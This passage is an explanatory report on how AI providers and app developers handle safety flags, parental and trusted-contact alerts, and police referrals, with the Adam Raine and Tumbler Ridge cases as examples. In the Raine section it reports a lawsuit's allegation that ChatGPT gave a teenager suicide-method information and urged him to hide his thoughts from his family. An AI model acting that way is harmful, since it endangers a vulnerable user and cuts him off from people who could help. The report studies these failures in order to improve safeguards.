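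OpenAI should fix that before it extends these blocks to other harms. Until then, developers can send OpenAI's warnings about individual identifiers straight to their own support staff, who could ask the student for an explanation before a block takes effect. OpenAI may also delay a user's answers while it runs extra checks, which would look to the student like a slow app.

The other companies have rougher equivalents. Anthropic lets developers choose whether to send user IDs. Microsoft has offered reports on potentially abusive users to Azure developers who send a user field, leaving any action to the developer. Google flags a developer's project for manual review if it keeps showing suspicious activity.

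Without user identifiers, counting flags by app puts large apps at a disadvantage. If a classifier wrongly flags one request in 2,000, an app that sends 2 million requests a day will get 1,000 false flags, while one that sends 2,000 will get one. A provider should divide an app's flags by its traffic before threatening action against the developer.

### What developers tell providers

Providers' rules make developers responsible for what their users do. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* applies this to apps of every size, and Anthropic requires additional safeguards when an app lets minors talk to Claude directly. These rules require developers to prevent misuse, but the guidance doesn't ask them to give Anthropic the names of users they have flagged. If the writing app bans someone for planning an attack, the provider may notice only that requests from one ID have stopped.

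A developer helps the provider most by reporting its classifier's mistakes. OpenAI asks people who report repeated wrongful blocks to include the safety message, the model, the time, the request ID and a short description with private details removed. The writing app could report that a flagged request came from a long crime novel, without sending the novel. It should also report harmful answers that the classifier missed, since the provider can't learn about those from appeals.

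If the developer has confirmed a grave threat, it can send the provider the identifier, the request IDs and the kind of harm. The provider can use these to look for related accounts and rarely needs the user's name.

EU law will add a duty for some apps. Article 26 of the AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems (deployers) to inform the provider immediately when they identify a serious incident, and then the distributor and the authorities. Serious incidents include a death or serious harm to someone's health, so an ordinary flag wouldn't count. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and marking exams, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

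This duty may not include informing the company that made the model. Under the Act, the "provider" is whoever puts the high-risk system on the market under its own name. If a school buys an exam-marking product that runs on an OpenAI model, Article 26 requires the school to inform the product's maker, but not OpenAI. A writing app probably isn't high-risk. For most apps, then, any duty to pass information to the model's maker has to be written into the contract.

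### Where the provider can't see

When a developer buys a model through a cloud company, the model's maker may never see a flagged conversation. Microsoft promises Azure customers that their prompts aren't available to OpenAI, even when they use OpenAI's models. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models, data from earlier Claude models stayed inside Amazon's cloud. But in June, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers using Claude Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep their prompts for 30 days and have people review them. In August, Anthropic still required at least 30 days' retention for its strongest models on every platform.

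CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic dropped the requirement in September after business customers objected. By October, AWS was storing the traffic itself and not sharing it with model makers. In November, Google still required its cloud customers to share Fable 5 data with Anthropic.

| Model and where it runs | What the cloud company keeps to check for abuse | Whether the model's maker gets it |
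|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models on Azure | Some flagged prompts and answers, for human review | No |
| OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock | Flagged traffic, for up to 30 days | No |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock | All traffic, for up to 30 days | No |
| Claude Fable 5 on Google Cloud | All traffic, for up to 30 days | Yes |

Some customers are exempt from these defaults. The arrangement protects customers' secrets, but it also splits the evidence of misuse between companies. Someone who spreads a hacking campaign across Azure, Bedrock and OpenAI's own service can look like a light user to each company.

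Under a zero data retention contract, the provider doesn't keep prompts or answers once it has processed them. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this, but a provider that keeps nothing can't easily notice a pattern that builds up over weeks. For these customers, OpenAI adds checks on individual requests, which can cause an error halfway through an answer. Its agent alerts also leave out the reason for the alert.

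Microsoft lets some customers turn off storage and human review, but acknowledges that this may make detection less accurate. Customers qualify only if they are managed by a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme, and they must meet further conditions. Automated review can continue, and if it finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may ask the customer to turn human review back on.

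Anthropic is trying a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls. Until it's ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with zero retention. Storing the data this way should work well for a bank worried about leaks. It's less reassuring if the customer is the suspect, unless Anthropic can stop that customer from deleting the evidence.

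Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may have no provider monitoring their use. AWS exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models from the storage it applies to OpenAI's other models on Bedrock. A developer that runs one of these models on its own computers can also run its own classifier, but if it doesn't, no provider will contact it about a conversation.

In all these cases, the developer's logs may be the only record of what happened. Developers should decide in advance how long to keep flagged conversations and who may open them, because it will be too late to start recording after a death or an attack.

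### What providers tell each other

A user banned from one chatbot can switch to another the same day. Providers therefore share some of what they learn, mostly about the methods people use to misuse their systems. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic published a report on a criminal who had used its coding tool to extort at least 17 organisations. Anthropic banned the criminal's accounts and gave technical details to the authorities. Other companies could use the report to look for the same behaviour.

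AI companies can also share information privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced models. The announcement included no figures on how often a warning from one member leads another to ban anyone.

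Sharing names would be far riskier than sharing methods. In the billion-user example, 500 of the people still flagged after human review were innocent. If the company banned them and four rivals copied the list, each innocent person would lose access to five chatbots and have to appeal to companies that had never seen their conversations. Sharing names can also make one mistake look like two independent warnings, if one provider flags the novelist because another did and then reports its own flag back.

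Under the GDPR, a provider needs a legal basis to give a rival someone's personal data, and a hashed email address generally still counts as personal data if somebody can link it to a person. Under competition law, a court may treat an agreement between rivals to refuse the same customers as an illegal boycott, and a list of banned developers would also reveal who buys from whom.

Providers can reduce both risks by sharing attack methods widely but sharing identities only when a human reviewer has confirmed a grave threat. The company that receives a name should investigate and decide for itself. It should also record where the name came from, so the company that shared it can send a correction if it reverses the ban.

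### When the developer is the abuser

A fraud ring can open a developer account just as an honest business can, and an email about its violations would go to the people committing them. The ring can also invent user identifiers. If it spreads 900 requests for phishing messages over 900 made-up users, each user has only one flag.

The provider can look at the whole account to judge whether the developer is the source of the flagged conversations. A real writing app might have flags on 40 of its 50,000 users. If 900 of an app's 1,000 users have flags and hardly any of them discuss anything else, the developer is probably the source. The provider should then treat the developer like any other suspected user, sharing the broad rule but withholding details that would help the developer start again. Microsoft's exception for severe or recurring abuse, where the customer may get no chance to explain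 first, makes sense here.

The app's users may be victims, for example if they have typed their bank details into a fake budgeting tool. The provider has only the identifiers that the fraudulent developer supplied, so it can't warn the users. It can cut off the app and pass what it knows to the police.

### Flags at work and at school

When the customer is an employer, a flag can reach someone with power over the user's job. OpenAI lets organisations receive alerts about their staff's ChatGPT and Codex activity, and about the apps the organisations build. These alerts come from the monitoring of agents, so an alert may mean the software misread an instruction. A manager who sees an employee's name beside "unintended destructive activity" could easily blame the employee.

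Employers can often see more than flags. Anthropic offers a compliance tool that lets an organisation list its members' chats. Companies need such records to investigate leaks or respond to a court. But employees also use work accounts to ask about depression, pregnancy or joining a union, and a flag on such a chat gives someone at the company a reason to open it.

Before staff start, the employer should tell them what it can see, and it should keep flags away from line managers unless the matter concerns work. A flag about self-harm should go to occupational health or another named person who doesn't decide on pay or dismissal. From December 2027, the AI Act will require employers in the EU to inform workers before using a high-risk system at work, but an ordinary chatbot usually won't qualify.

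Schools have a stronger reason to look at flagged conversations, because they have a duty to protect pupils. There may also be several companies between a school and the model provider. Playlab, for example, lets teachers build classroom apps on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta. Some school products show teachers the full conversation with the flagged parts marked.

Suppose 1,000 pupils send 20 messages each a week, and the classifier wrongly flags one message in 2,000. That makes 10 false flags a week. If it also catches one pupil in real danger, 10 of the 11 conversations that staff open will be from children who were not in danger, some of whom may have been writing about their sexuality or a fight at home. A trained member of staff responsible for child protection should read the flagged conversations, and the class teacher should hear only what they need to know. The next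 section discusses whether to tell parents.

### Making sure somebody tells the user

According to Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google notifies people directly when it confirms a violation in its own products. In a third-party app, the provider usually can't contact the user, because the developer has hashed her email address to protect her privacy. The developer may assume that whoever blocked the request also explained why. The novelist then hears from neither and concludes that the app is broken.

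The company that runs the login screen should tell her. A contract could put it like this:

> If the Provider blocks, restricts or reroutes an end user's request, it will promptly give the Developer the request ID, the rule involved and the length of any restriction. The Developer will tell the end user in the app and forward any appeal to the Provider, which will answer within 14 days. Either party may delay notice for up to 30 days if it records a specific safety or legal reason.

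The contract needs an exception for cases where the developer itself is under suspicion. The novelist's appeal should go first to the developer, which already has the manuscript.

### One message in a companion app

Suppose a companion app with 40,000 users and five staff lets people talk to an invented character called Robin. At 1:40 one morning, a man who has talked to Robin every night for months writes that he doesn't want to be alive tomorrow. The developer's server sends his message to the model, along with the instructions for playing Robin, some of the earlier conversation and the identifier "user_9c41".

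If things go well, the model answers warmly, asks whether he is safe and gives him a crisis line. Anthropic has worked with ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation, so that Claude can respond to such messages instead of refusing to engage. But the developer receives a good answer as an ordinary successful response, with no refusal and no category, so nobody at the developer will know that anything happened unless it runs its own check.

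App developers who use OpenAI's models can request moderation scores along with the model's answer. They shouldn't rely on these scores alone, since OpenAI's moderation endpoint flagged very few of Kim and colleagues' counselling transcripts.

A refusal would be much worse. None of Anthropic's named categories is self-harm, so the developer would probably receive "general_harms" or no category, which could equally mean fraud or harassment. If the developer hasn't planned for this, the man sees an empty message from Robin. The app should show a crisis message whenever an answer fails and its own check finds any sign of self-harm. That check can be very sensitive, because a false alarm only adds a few lines of text.

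The provider can't phone a user it knows only as "user_9c41". If the app runs through Azure, Microsoft's content filter has a self-harm category and can react immediately, but its abuse monitoring looks for repeated misconduct and emails the developer. OpenAI wouldn't see the message. With zero retention, the app may hold the only copy by 1:41.

The job of responding to a flag falls to the app developer. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, already requires operators to have a protocol for suicidal thoughts that includes referring users to crisis services. The app should show a crisis line at once, keep the conversation open and, if the flag is high-confidence, alert a person on call. A company with five staff may have nobody available at night. If so, it should tell users when they sign up that no one reads their messages overnight, and put most of its effort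 into the automatic reply.

The provider shouldn't count his message as a violation by him or by the app. Lonely people use companion apps, so an honest developer's app will produce many self-harm flags. If the developer could lose access to the model because of those flags, it would have a reason to ban distressed users or to stop their messages from reaching the provider.

In the morning, somebody at the app should read the exchange. If the model answered badly, the developer can send the provider the request ID and a description without the man's name. The provider should then also read Robin's instructions. If the developer told Robin to talk users out of leaving, the provider has found a violation by the developer.

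## Telling parents and trusted contacts

The man who wrote to Robin was an adult, and the app had nobody else to contact. A teenager usually lives with someone who could check on them within a minute. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, lived with both his parents, and they learned what he had been telling ChatGPT only after he died.

### What OpenAI's systems recorded about Adam Raine

Raine began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork, and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in October, they allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, gave him information about suicide methods and urged him to hide his thoughts from his family.

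They also allege that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message he sent and flagged 377 for self-harm, including 181 that scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory had recorded that he was 16. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, and his parents discovered ChatGPT's role only because they searched his devices after his death.

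These are allegations, but if the numbers are right, they are a good argument against basing the decision to alert someone on a single message. The last photograph he uploaded, which showed his preparations, scored 0% for self-harm. The growing number of flags was a clearer sign than any one score. Repeated flags can have an innocent cause, as the novelist's did, but a reviewer who read these conversations would presumably have seen within minutes that the danger was real.

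But the reviewer would also have needed a way to tell his parents, and OpenAI had no alerts for parents until five months after he died.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's argument that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he first used it. This may help OpenAI dispute causation, but it does little to explain why nobody told his parents, because a system that directed him to help that often had presumably detected signs that he needed it.

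California's Judicial Council ordered that lawsuits over GPT-4o, the model Raine used, be coordinated in San Francisco, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. A court order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists his parents' suit among them. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August 2026. The families' cases against OpenAI were still in court on 1 December, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026).

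Besides damages, the Raines want an injunction that would make OpenAI tell parents whenever a minor expresses suicidal thoughts. OpenAI has since voluntarily built a narrower form of parental notification.

### How the alerts work

OpenAI announced alerts for parents a week after the Raines sued, and launched them on 29 September 2025 (*Introducing parental controls*, 2025). Staff who read a flagged chat and see signs of acute distress may alert the parent whose account is linked to the teenager's. The alert arrives by email, text or push notification, unless the parents have opted out (Jackson, *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*, 2025). OpenAI expects some false alarms and would rather send an alert than stay silent (HLTH, *OpenAI Introduces Parental Controls With Mental Health Notifications*, 2025).

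Meta followed in July 2026 with alerts about teenagers' chats with its chatbot, Meta AI. The alerts go to parents who use Instagram's supervision tools, at first in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada. Good Morning America's *Meta says it will alert parents* (2026) reports that Meta planned to expand them worldwide by the end of the year. In *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026), Meta promises that a person will review every flagged chat before Meta sends an alert. If the teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta will alert the parent.

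In February, Ortutay (2026) described a simpler alert that Instagram sends to supervising parents when a child repeatedly searches for terms clearly associated with suicide or self-harm. Google's Gemini had no such alerts in early November 2026, but Schenck (2026), in *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm*, found signs that Google was building them.

Character.AI, a companion app, introduced parental controls in March 2025, before OpenAI did, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Parents received a weekly email showing how long their teenager had spent on the app and with which characters. A parent could have learned from it that a son talked to one character for three hours a night, but not that he had mentioned suicide.

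Adults can choose their own recipient. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature, launched in May, that works like this:

1. The user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept the invitation.
2. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also suggests ways to start a conversation with that person.
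3. A small team of trained reviewers reads the exchange, usually aiming to finish within an hour.
4. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact gets a brief message with the general reason, a request to check in and a link to expert guidance. It contains no chat details.

Either person can end the arrangement at any time. The user is notified before the contact, so if the reviewers catch a false alarm, the only effect is that the user gets one unnecessary message. If the novelist had nominated her sister and then drafted a character's suicide note, she could have told ChatGPT it was fiction before anyone phoned her sister. OpenAI's April 2026 description of its parental alerts doesn't mention warning the teenager first.

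| System | Who sets it up | What triggers it | Human review | What the recipient learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT parental alerts | Parent and teenager link accounts | Signs of acute distress | Yes | Only what they need to keep the teenager safe |
| ChatGPT Trusted Contact | An adult user, with the contact's consent | Self-harm talk that suggests serious danger | Yes | The general reason |
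| Meta AI alerts | A parent using Instagram supervision | Signs of possible suicide or self-harm | Yes | That the chat raised concern, with expert resources |
| Character.AI weekly email | The teenager adds a parent's address | Nothing, since it is a routine report | No | Time spent and characters used |

The biggest weakness of all of these is that somebody has to set them up beforehand. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 64% of parents didn't know their teenager had used generative AI. Those parents are unlikely to have linked an account. Had OpenAI's alerts existed in early 2025, they would have helped the Raines only if Adam and a parent had linked their accounts.

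Even with linked accounts, the alerts may miss a lot. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families, tested ChatGPT's protections for teenagers with 450 prompts and triggered two parental alerts. OpenAI disputes the findings, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). The test also covered problems such as disordered eating, and many of the prompts may not have warranted an alert, so two in 450 isn't a detection rate. To judge the system, a parent would need to know how many prompts described an emergency and how many of those led to an alert.

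### What the law requires

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, requires operators to refer suicidal users to crisis services but doesn't require them to tell parents. An operator that shows a suicidal 14-year-old a hotline number and tells nobody else may therefore have met the law's requirements at that moment. From July 2027, operators must also report the number of these referrals each year. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must tell the user that they are talking to an AI and remind them to take a break at least every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

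Congress has considered going further. The CHAT Act, which Senator Jon Husted introduced in September 2025, would make companion-chatbot companies link each minor's account to a parent's and immediately inform the parent of "any interaction involving suicidal ideation". The GUARD Act, a bipartisan Senate bill introduced the next month, would instead ban AI companions for minors, leaving companies little to notify parents about. Neither had become law by the end of November 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) noted at that point that no federal law specifically required chatbot companies to guard against harm to children. The group wants Congress to impose a general duty of care, requiring companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm.

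The CHAT Act's wording is much broader than the companies' own triggers. "Any interaction" could include a girl asking how to help a suicidal friend, and "immediately" leaves no obvious time for a reviewer to notice that she is asking about someone else.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and build emotional connections with users. When a user explicitly threatens suicide or self-harm, the draft would require a human to take over the conversation and the company to promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Minors and elderly people would have to provide these contacts when they register. Minors' guardians could also receive real-time safety alerts and see a summary of the child's use of the service. The draft could change before adoption, so a company operating in China should work from the latest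 version.

The Chinese draft would avoid the set-up problem, because the company would collect the contact at registration even if the family hadn't thought about it. It would also take away a choice that Trusted Contact leaves to adults. A 70-year-old might have good reasons for not wanting her son to know that she's depressed.

### What parents want to know

Parents would like to hear about far more than emergencies. Driscoll and colleagues interviewed 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18 and showed them up to 12 exchanges between a child and a chatbot, written by an OpenAI model. Four other parents had helped choose exchanges that were realistic but divisive. One child asks how to start a small fire in their room without getting caught, another wants to get perfect scores and never make a mistake in class, and a third writes only "I love you."

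Most of the parents wanted real-time notice, such as a text message, when their child asked about sensitive or potentially concerning topics. They often worried less about what the chatbot said than about why the child had asked, and a majority objected when the chatbot took a request too literally without finding out why the child had made it. They also wanted controls they could adjust to the child's age.

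With 24 parents, the study can show what kinds of things parents want, but not how common each view is. The exchanges were also mild and one turn long. It's easy to ask for an alert about every worrying question after reading 12 of them in an interview, but too many alerts would soon go unread, as with notices to users. Driscoll and colleagues didn't interview any children, who might have had different views about the text messages.

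### What teenagers might stop saying

The best evidence on teenagers' side comes from medicine. In a randomised trial published in JAMA, Ford, Millstein and colleagues (1997) asked 562 Californian high school students to listen to a recording of a doctor's appointment and imagine being the patient. Depending on the recording, the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions, or didn't mention it.

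Fifty-three percent of the students who heard no promise said they would go back to that doctor, compared with 62% of those who heard a promise with exceptions and 72% of those who heard a complete one. With the two promise groups combined, hearing a promise also raised the share willing to discuss sex, drugs and mental health from 39% to about 47%.

An alert limited to self-harm amounts to a promise of confidentiality with an exception. If teenagers respond to chatbots as they do to doctors, they will be somewhat less candid than they would be with total privacy, but they may trust a company that explains the exception clearly more than one that says nothing. The comparison is limited because the students were only predicting what they would do, and a chatbot available at 2 a.m. may feel more private than any doctor.

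Another JAMA study suggests keeping sex and sexuality out of the alerts altogether. Reddy, Fleming and Swain (2002) surveyed 950 girls under 18 at family planning clinics in Wisconsin. Of these, 59% said they would stop using some or all of the clinics' sexual health services, or delay testing or treatment for infections, if the clinics had to tell their parents they were seeking contraceptives. Almost none said they would stop having sex, so telling their parents would have done very little to make them safer.

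Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that teenagers who stop confiding in one chatbot may move to others with fewer safeguards, often without their parents' knowledge. A company should count this as a drawback of alerts, but it can't be decisive, or the least careful app would set the standard for all the others.

### Why false alarms are more tolerable here

Suicidal thoughts are much more common than plans for mass murder, so flags for them are more likely to be correct. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the same rate held among 1 million teenagers with linked accounts, 1,500 of them would have such conversations in a given week. A detector that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the others would produce about 1,200 correct flags and 1,000 wrong ones.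 More than half the flags would be correct even before human review, compared with 0.09% in the earlier example about violence.

Suppose strict reviewers pass on 90% of the true cases and 20% of the false ones. Parents would receive 1,080 justified alerts and 200 false alarms. If the reviewers instead followed Meta's policy and sent the ambiguous cases too, they might pass on 98% of the true cases and half the false ones, for 1,176 justified alerts and 500 false alarms. Meta's policy would reach 96 more teenagers in danger but also send 300 more false alarms, or about three for each additional teenager.

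In most families, it is worth accepting some false alarms to avoid missing a real case. A false alarm, perhaps set off by a song lyric or an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*, means a frightened parent and an embarrassing conversation, while missing a real case could mean a death. Alerts can do more harm if parents respond by taking away the phone or punishing the child, which is one reason to send guidance with them.

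### When the parent is the danger

The calculation also assumes that the parent will help. Suppose a girl writes that she wants to die because her father beats her, and her father is the linked parent. The alert doesn't quote her, but he will want to know what she told the chatbot, and she may be alone with him when he asks. If 3% of the 1,676 alerts in the cautious version went to dangerous parents, that would be about 50 a week. The true share could well be higher, since abuse makes some teenagers suicidal.

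If a gay teenager is afraid of how his parents would react to his sexuality, an alert that mentions only self-harm avoids revealing it, which is the strongest reason for leaving out the transcript. The alert still gives his parents a reason to search his phone, so the reviewer should avoid naming the cause of the distress, even in general terms. Parents can act on "self-harm came up" without being told about "distress about a relationship with a boy," which could put him in danger.

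Even a short alert to her father could harm the girl whose father beats her, so the company needs to contact someone else. When a family links accounts, the company could ask for a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, whom the teenager chooses and the parent accepts. If the conversation suggests that the parent is part of the problem, the reviewer would alert the second adult instead. A violent father could refuse to accept anyone, so the reviewer also needs to be able to contact a child protection service.

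Teenagers write that they hate their parents for all sorts of reasons, and a reviewer who took each complaint as evidence of abuse would fail to tell many good parents. The alert should go to someone other than the parent if the teenager gives a specific account of violence or clearly fears what the parent would do on finding out, but not because of ordinary anger about a curfew.

### Telling the teenager first

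Teenagers should usually get the same warning that Trusted Contact gives adults. This lets them speak to their parents before the company does, correct a misunderstanding, or explain why home isn't safe. But a teenager who is close to acting might hurry or leave the house after being warned. In an emergency, the company should message the teenager and the parents at the same time, without waiting for a reply.

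In an invented example, the message to the teenager might read:

> We're worried about you. Someone on our safety team is reading this conversation now and may ask your mum to check on you. We won't show her what you wrote. You're not in trouble. If it isn't safe for her to know, you can tell us here and we can contact your aunt instead. You can keep talking, or reach a crisis counsellor below at any time.

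The company shouldn't offer the aunt unless it has her number. The parent's message needs to produce a calm visit to the bedroom, and quickly:

> Something Maya wrote tonight suggests she may be thinking about hurting herself. A trained reviewer read it at 9:40 p.m. Please go to her now, ask how she is feeling and listen. Let her know she isn't in trouble. We could be wrong, and we can't share her messages. If she is in immediate danger, call your local emergency number. The link below has advice on what to say.

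Parents who feel they can't help without knowing what their daughter wrote can ask her, and they will probably learn more from that conversation than from the transcript. If nobody opens the alert within half an hour, the reviewer should contact the aunt, and also the emergency services if the danger is immediate.

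## Telling the police about threats of violence

A company should have stronger evidence before it refers a user to the police than before it alerts a parent. A mistaken alert to Maya's mother would lead to an awkward conversation, but wrongly telling the police that the novelist may be planning an attack could bring armed officers to her door. In June 2025, OpenAI decided that its evidence about a user in British Columbia wasn't strong enough for a referral, and that user killed eight people eight months later.

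### The Tumbler Ridge case

OpenAI's automated system flagged the user's ChatGPT account that June. Michigan Public (2026) reports that one of the lawsuits over the shooting alleges the flag was for "gun violence activity and planning". Human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact them. On 26 February, 16 days after the shooting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that, based on what the company could see in June, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026).

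The lawsuit alleges that the safety team urged management to notify the authorities and that the company's leaders chose to close the account instead. British Columbia has also sued, and Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports that the province names Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, among those who overruled the staff. The province bases this claim on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI has acknowledged that it considered alerting the police, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026), so the dispute is over what the staff recommended and who overruled them.

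The attacker opened a second account. OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return missed it, and the company found the account only after the attacker's name became public. On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then an educational assistant and five students at her former school in Tumbler Ridge, and then herself. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack.

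Outsiders can't yet judge whether the June decision was reasonable, because they haven't seen the conversations. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports the provincial attorney general's complaint that OpenAI wouldn't give the conversations to her government either. Many people write alarming things about guns and never hurt anyone, and a reviewer in June didn't know what would happen in February.

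Banning a user does very little to stop a shooting. The attacker can switch to another chatbot in minutes, and the company loses its best view of what the attacker is planning. A company that thinks a user might kill someone shouldn't treat a ban as a milder form of referral to the police.

### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account if it discovered it today. In June 2025, the company looked for credible and imminent planning and did not find it. Under its newer criteria, it looks for an imminent and credible risk, and a user can qualify without ever discussing a target, a means or a time. For example, someone who writes every night about hating his old school and admiring past shooters, but never mentions a plan, might not have met the criteria in June 2025 but could meet them now. Mental health and behavioural experts also help assess difficult cases.

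OpenAI kept the word "imminent" when it made the change. The word appears in Gizmodo's account of the company's earlier practice, in O'Leary's letter, and in the description that OpenAI published in April 2026. This is odd because the attack came eight months after the ban. If OpenAI would now refer the account, either it treats some dangers as imminent without knowing when they will happen, or the conversations contained something that the June reviewers discounted. A company that uses the word in its policy should say whether it means hours, weeks or months.

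O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining the criteria with experts "several months" earlier, which may well have been before the shooting. If so, the company already had criteria that this account would have met, and it still had a record of the closed account. Her letter doesn't mention any review of old bans.

A company that loosens its criteria should apply the new criteria to recent cases as well as future ones. If 2,000 closed accounts had reached a detailed investigation in the past year, rereading them at an hour each would take one person about a year, a small effort compared with the harm of missing another case like this one.

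O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems. The contacts could save hours in an emergency, because someone reviewing chats in San Francisco may not know which police force covers a town of a few thousand people in northern British Columbia.

### More than 200 referrals

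The figure of more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 comes from a 30 October post, listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page as "Community safety report and new protections for teens". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the post doesn't break the figure down by place or outcome, or compare it with an earlier quarter. So the number could have risen or fallen since Tumbler Ridge, and a rise could mean looser criteria, better detection or more dangerous users.

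That number is still large compared with the number of emergency requests from governments. OpenAI received 28 such requests for user data in the first half of 2026. In the next quarter alone, it made roughly seven times as many disclosures on its own initiative. In emergencies, OpenAI's own criteria probably matter more than the rules on what the police may demand.

OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and Rijo followed the two news links it cites as support. One leads to a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The authorities alleged that his chats over a two-month period included plans to murder his son, who was eight, and to attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an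 order to stay away from his son.

The referral may have saved the boy's life. But the farmer denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that OpenAI handed over the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies. If that's true, the omission is serious, because the replies could show that the farmer was using ChatGPT to write a story, or that the chatbot had steered the conversation towards violence. A company that makes a referral should send both sides of the conversation.

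Anthropic's Florida referral, over messages about shooting up a sheriff's office, also ended in an arrest. An arrest means the police found the report convincing, but it is weaker evidence of a real threat than a conviction or the discovery of a weapon.

OpenAI's promised safety report will cover the second half of 2026 and include anonymised examples and "relevant data". The most useful data would be the number of cases that OpenAI investigated but didn't refer, and what later happened in a sample of both referred and unreferred cases. The police often won't volunteer the outcome, so the company should ask them after a few months. Without this information, readers couldn't tell whether 200 referrals had prevented attacks or frightened harmless people, such as novelists.

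### From a therapist's patient to a chatbot's user

The lawsuits are about whether OpenAI, which nobody disputes was free to ban the account, also had a legal duty to warn. The argument for that duty starts from a murder in 1969. Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could readily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him, thought he seemed rational, and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

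People in the United States usually have no legal duty to protect a stranger from somebody else. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court made an exception for therapists because of their special relationship with their patients. Therapists must take reasonable care to protect another person if they conclude, or by the standards of their profession should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to that person. They may need to warn the victim, tell the police or do something else.

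British Columbia and a local school board sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) describes the eight claims. The first extends Tarasoff from therapists to AI companies. The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers identified a credible risk and recommended telling the police, and that the company's leaders refused. The claim is less demanding than Tarasoff in one respect, because the psychologist in Tarasoff had already told the police and the court held that this might not have been enough.

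In other respects it asks for much more. A therapist meets the patient and has professional standards for judging danger, while OpenAI has text from hundreds of millions of strangers. Another difficulty is whether the threats identified a victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The same court held that the county had no duty to warn the police or local parents, because he hadn't threatened an identifiable victim. If the Tumbler Ridge conversations never mentioned the school or the family, OpenAI will surely cite this case.

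The province's best reply is that OpenAI already knew of the danger. If the allegations are true, its staff had seen it when they read these conversations, so nobody is asking the company to predict violence among hundreds of millions of users. But a duty that depends on what reviewers know would give companies a reason to employ fewer reviewers. A court could instead base the duty on what a reasonable company would have noticed, though that would push companies to monitor all users more closely.

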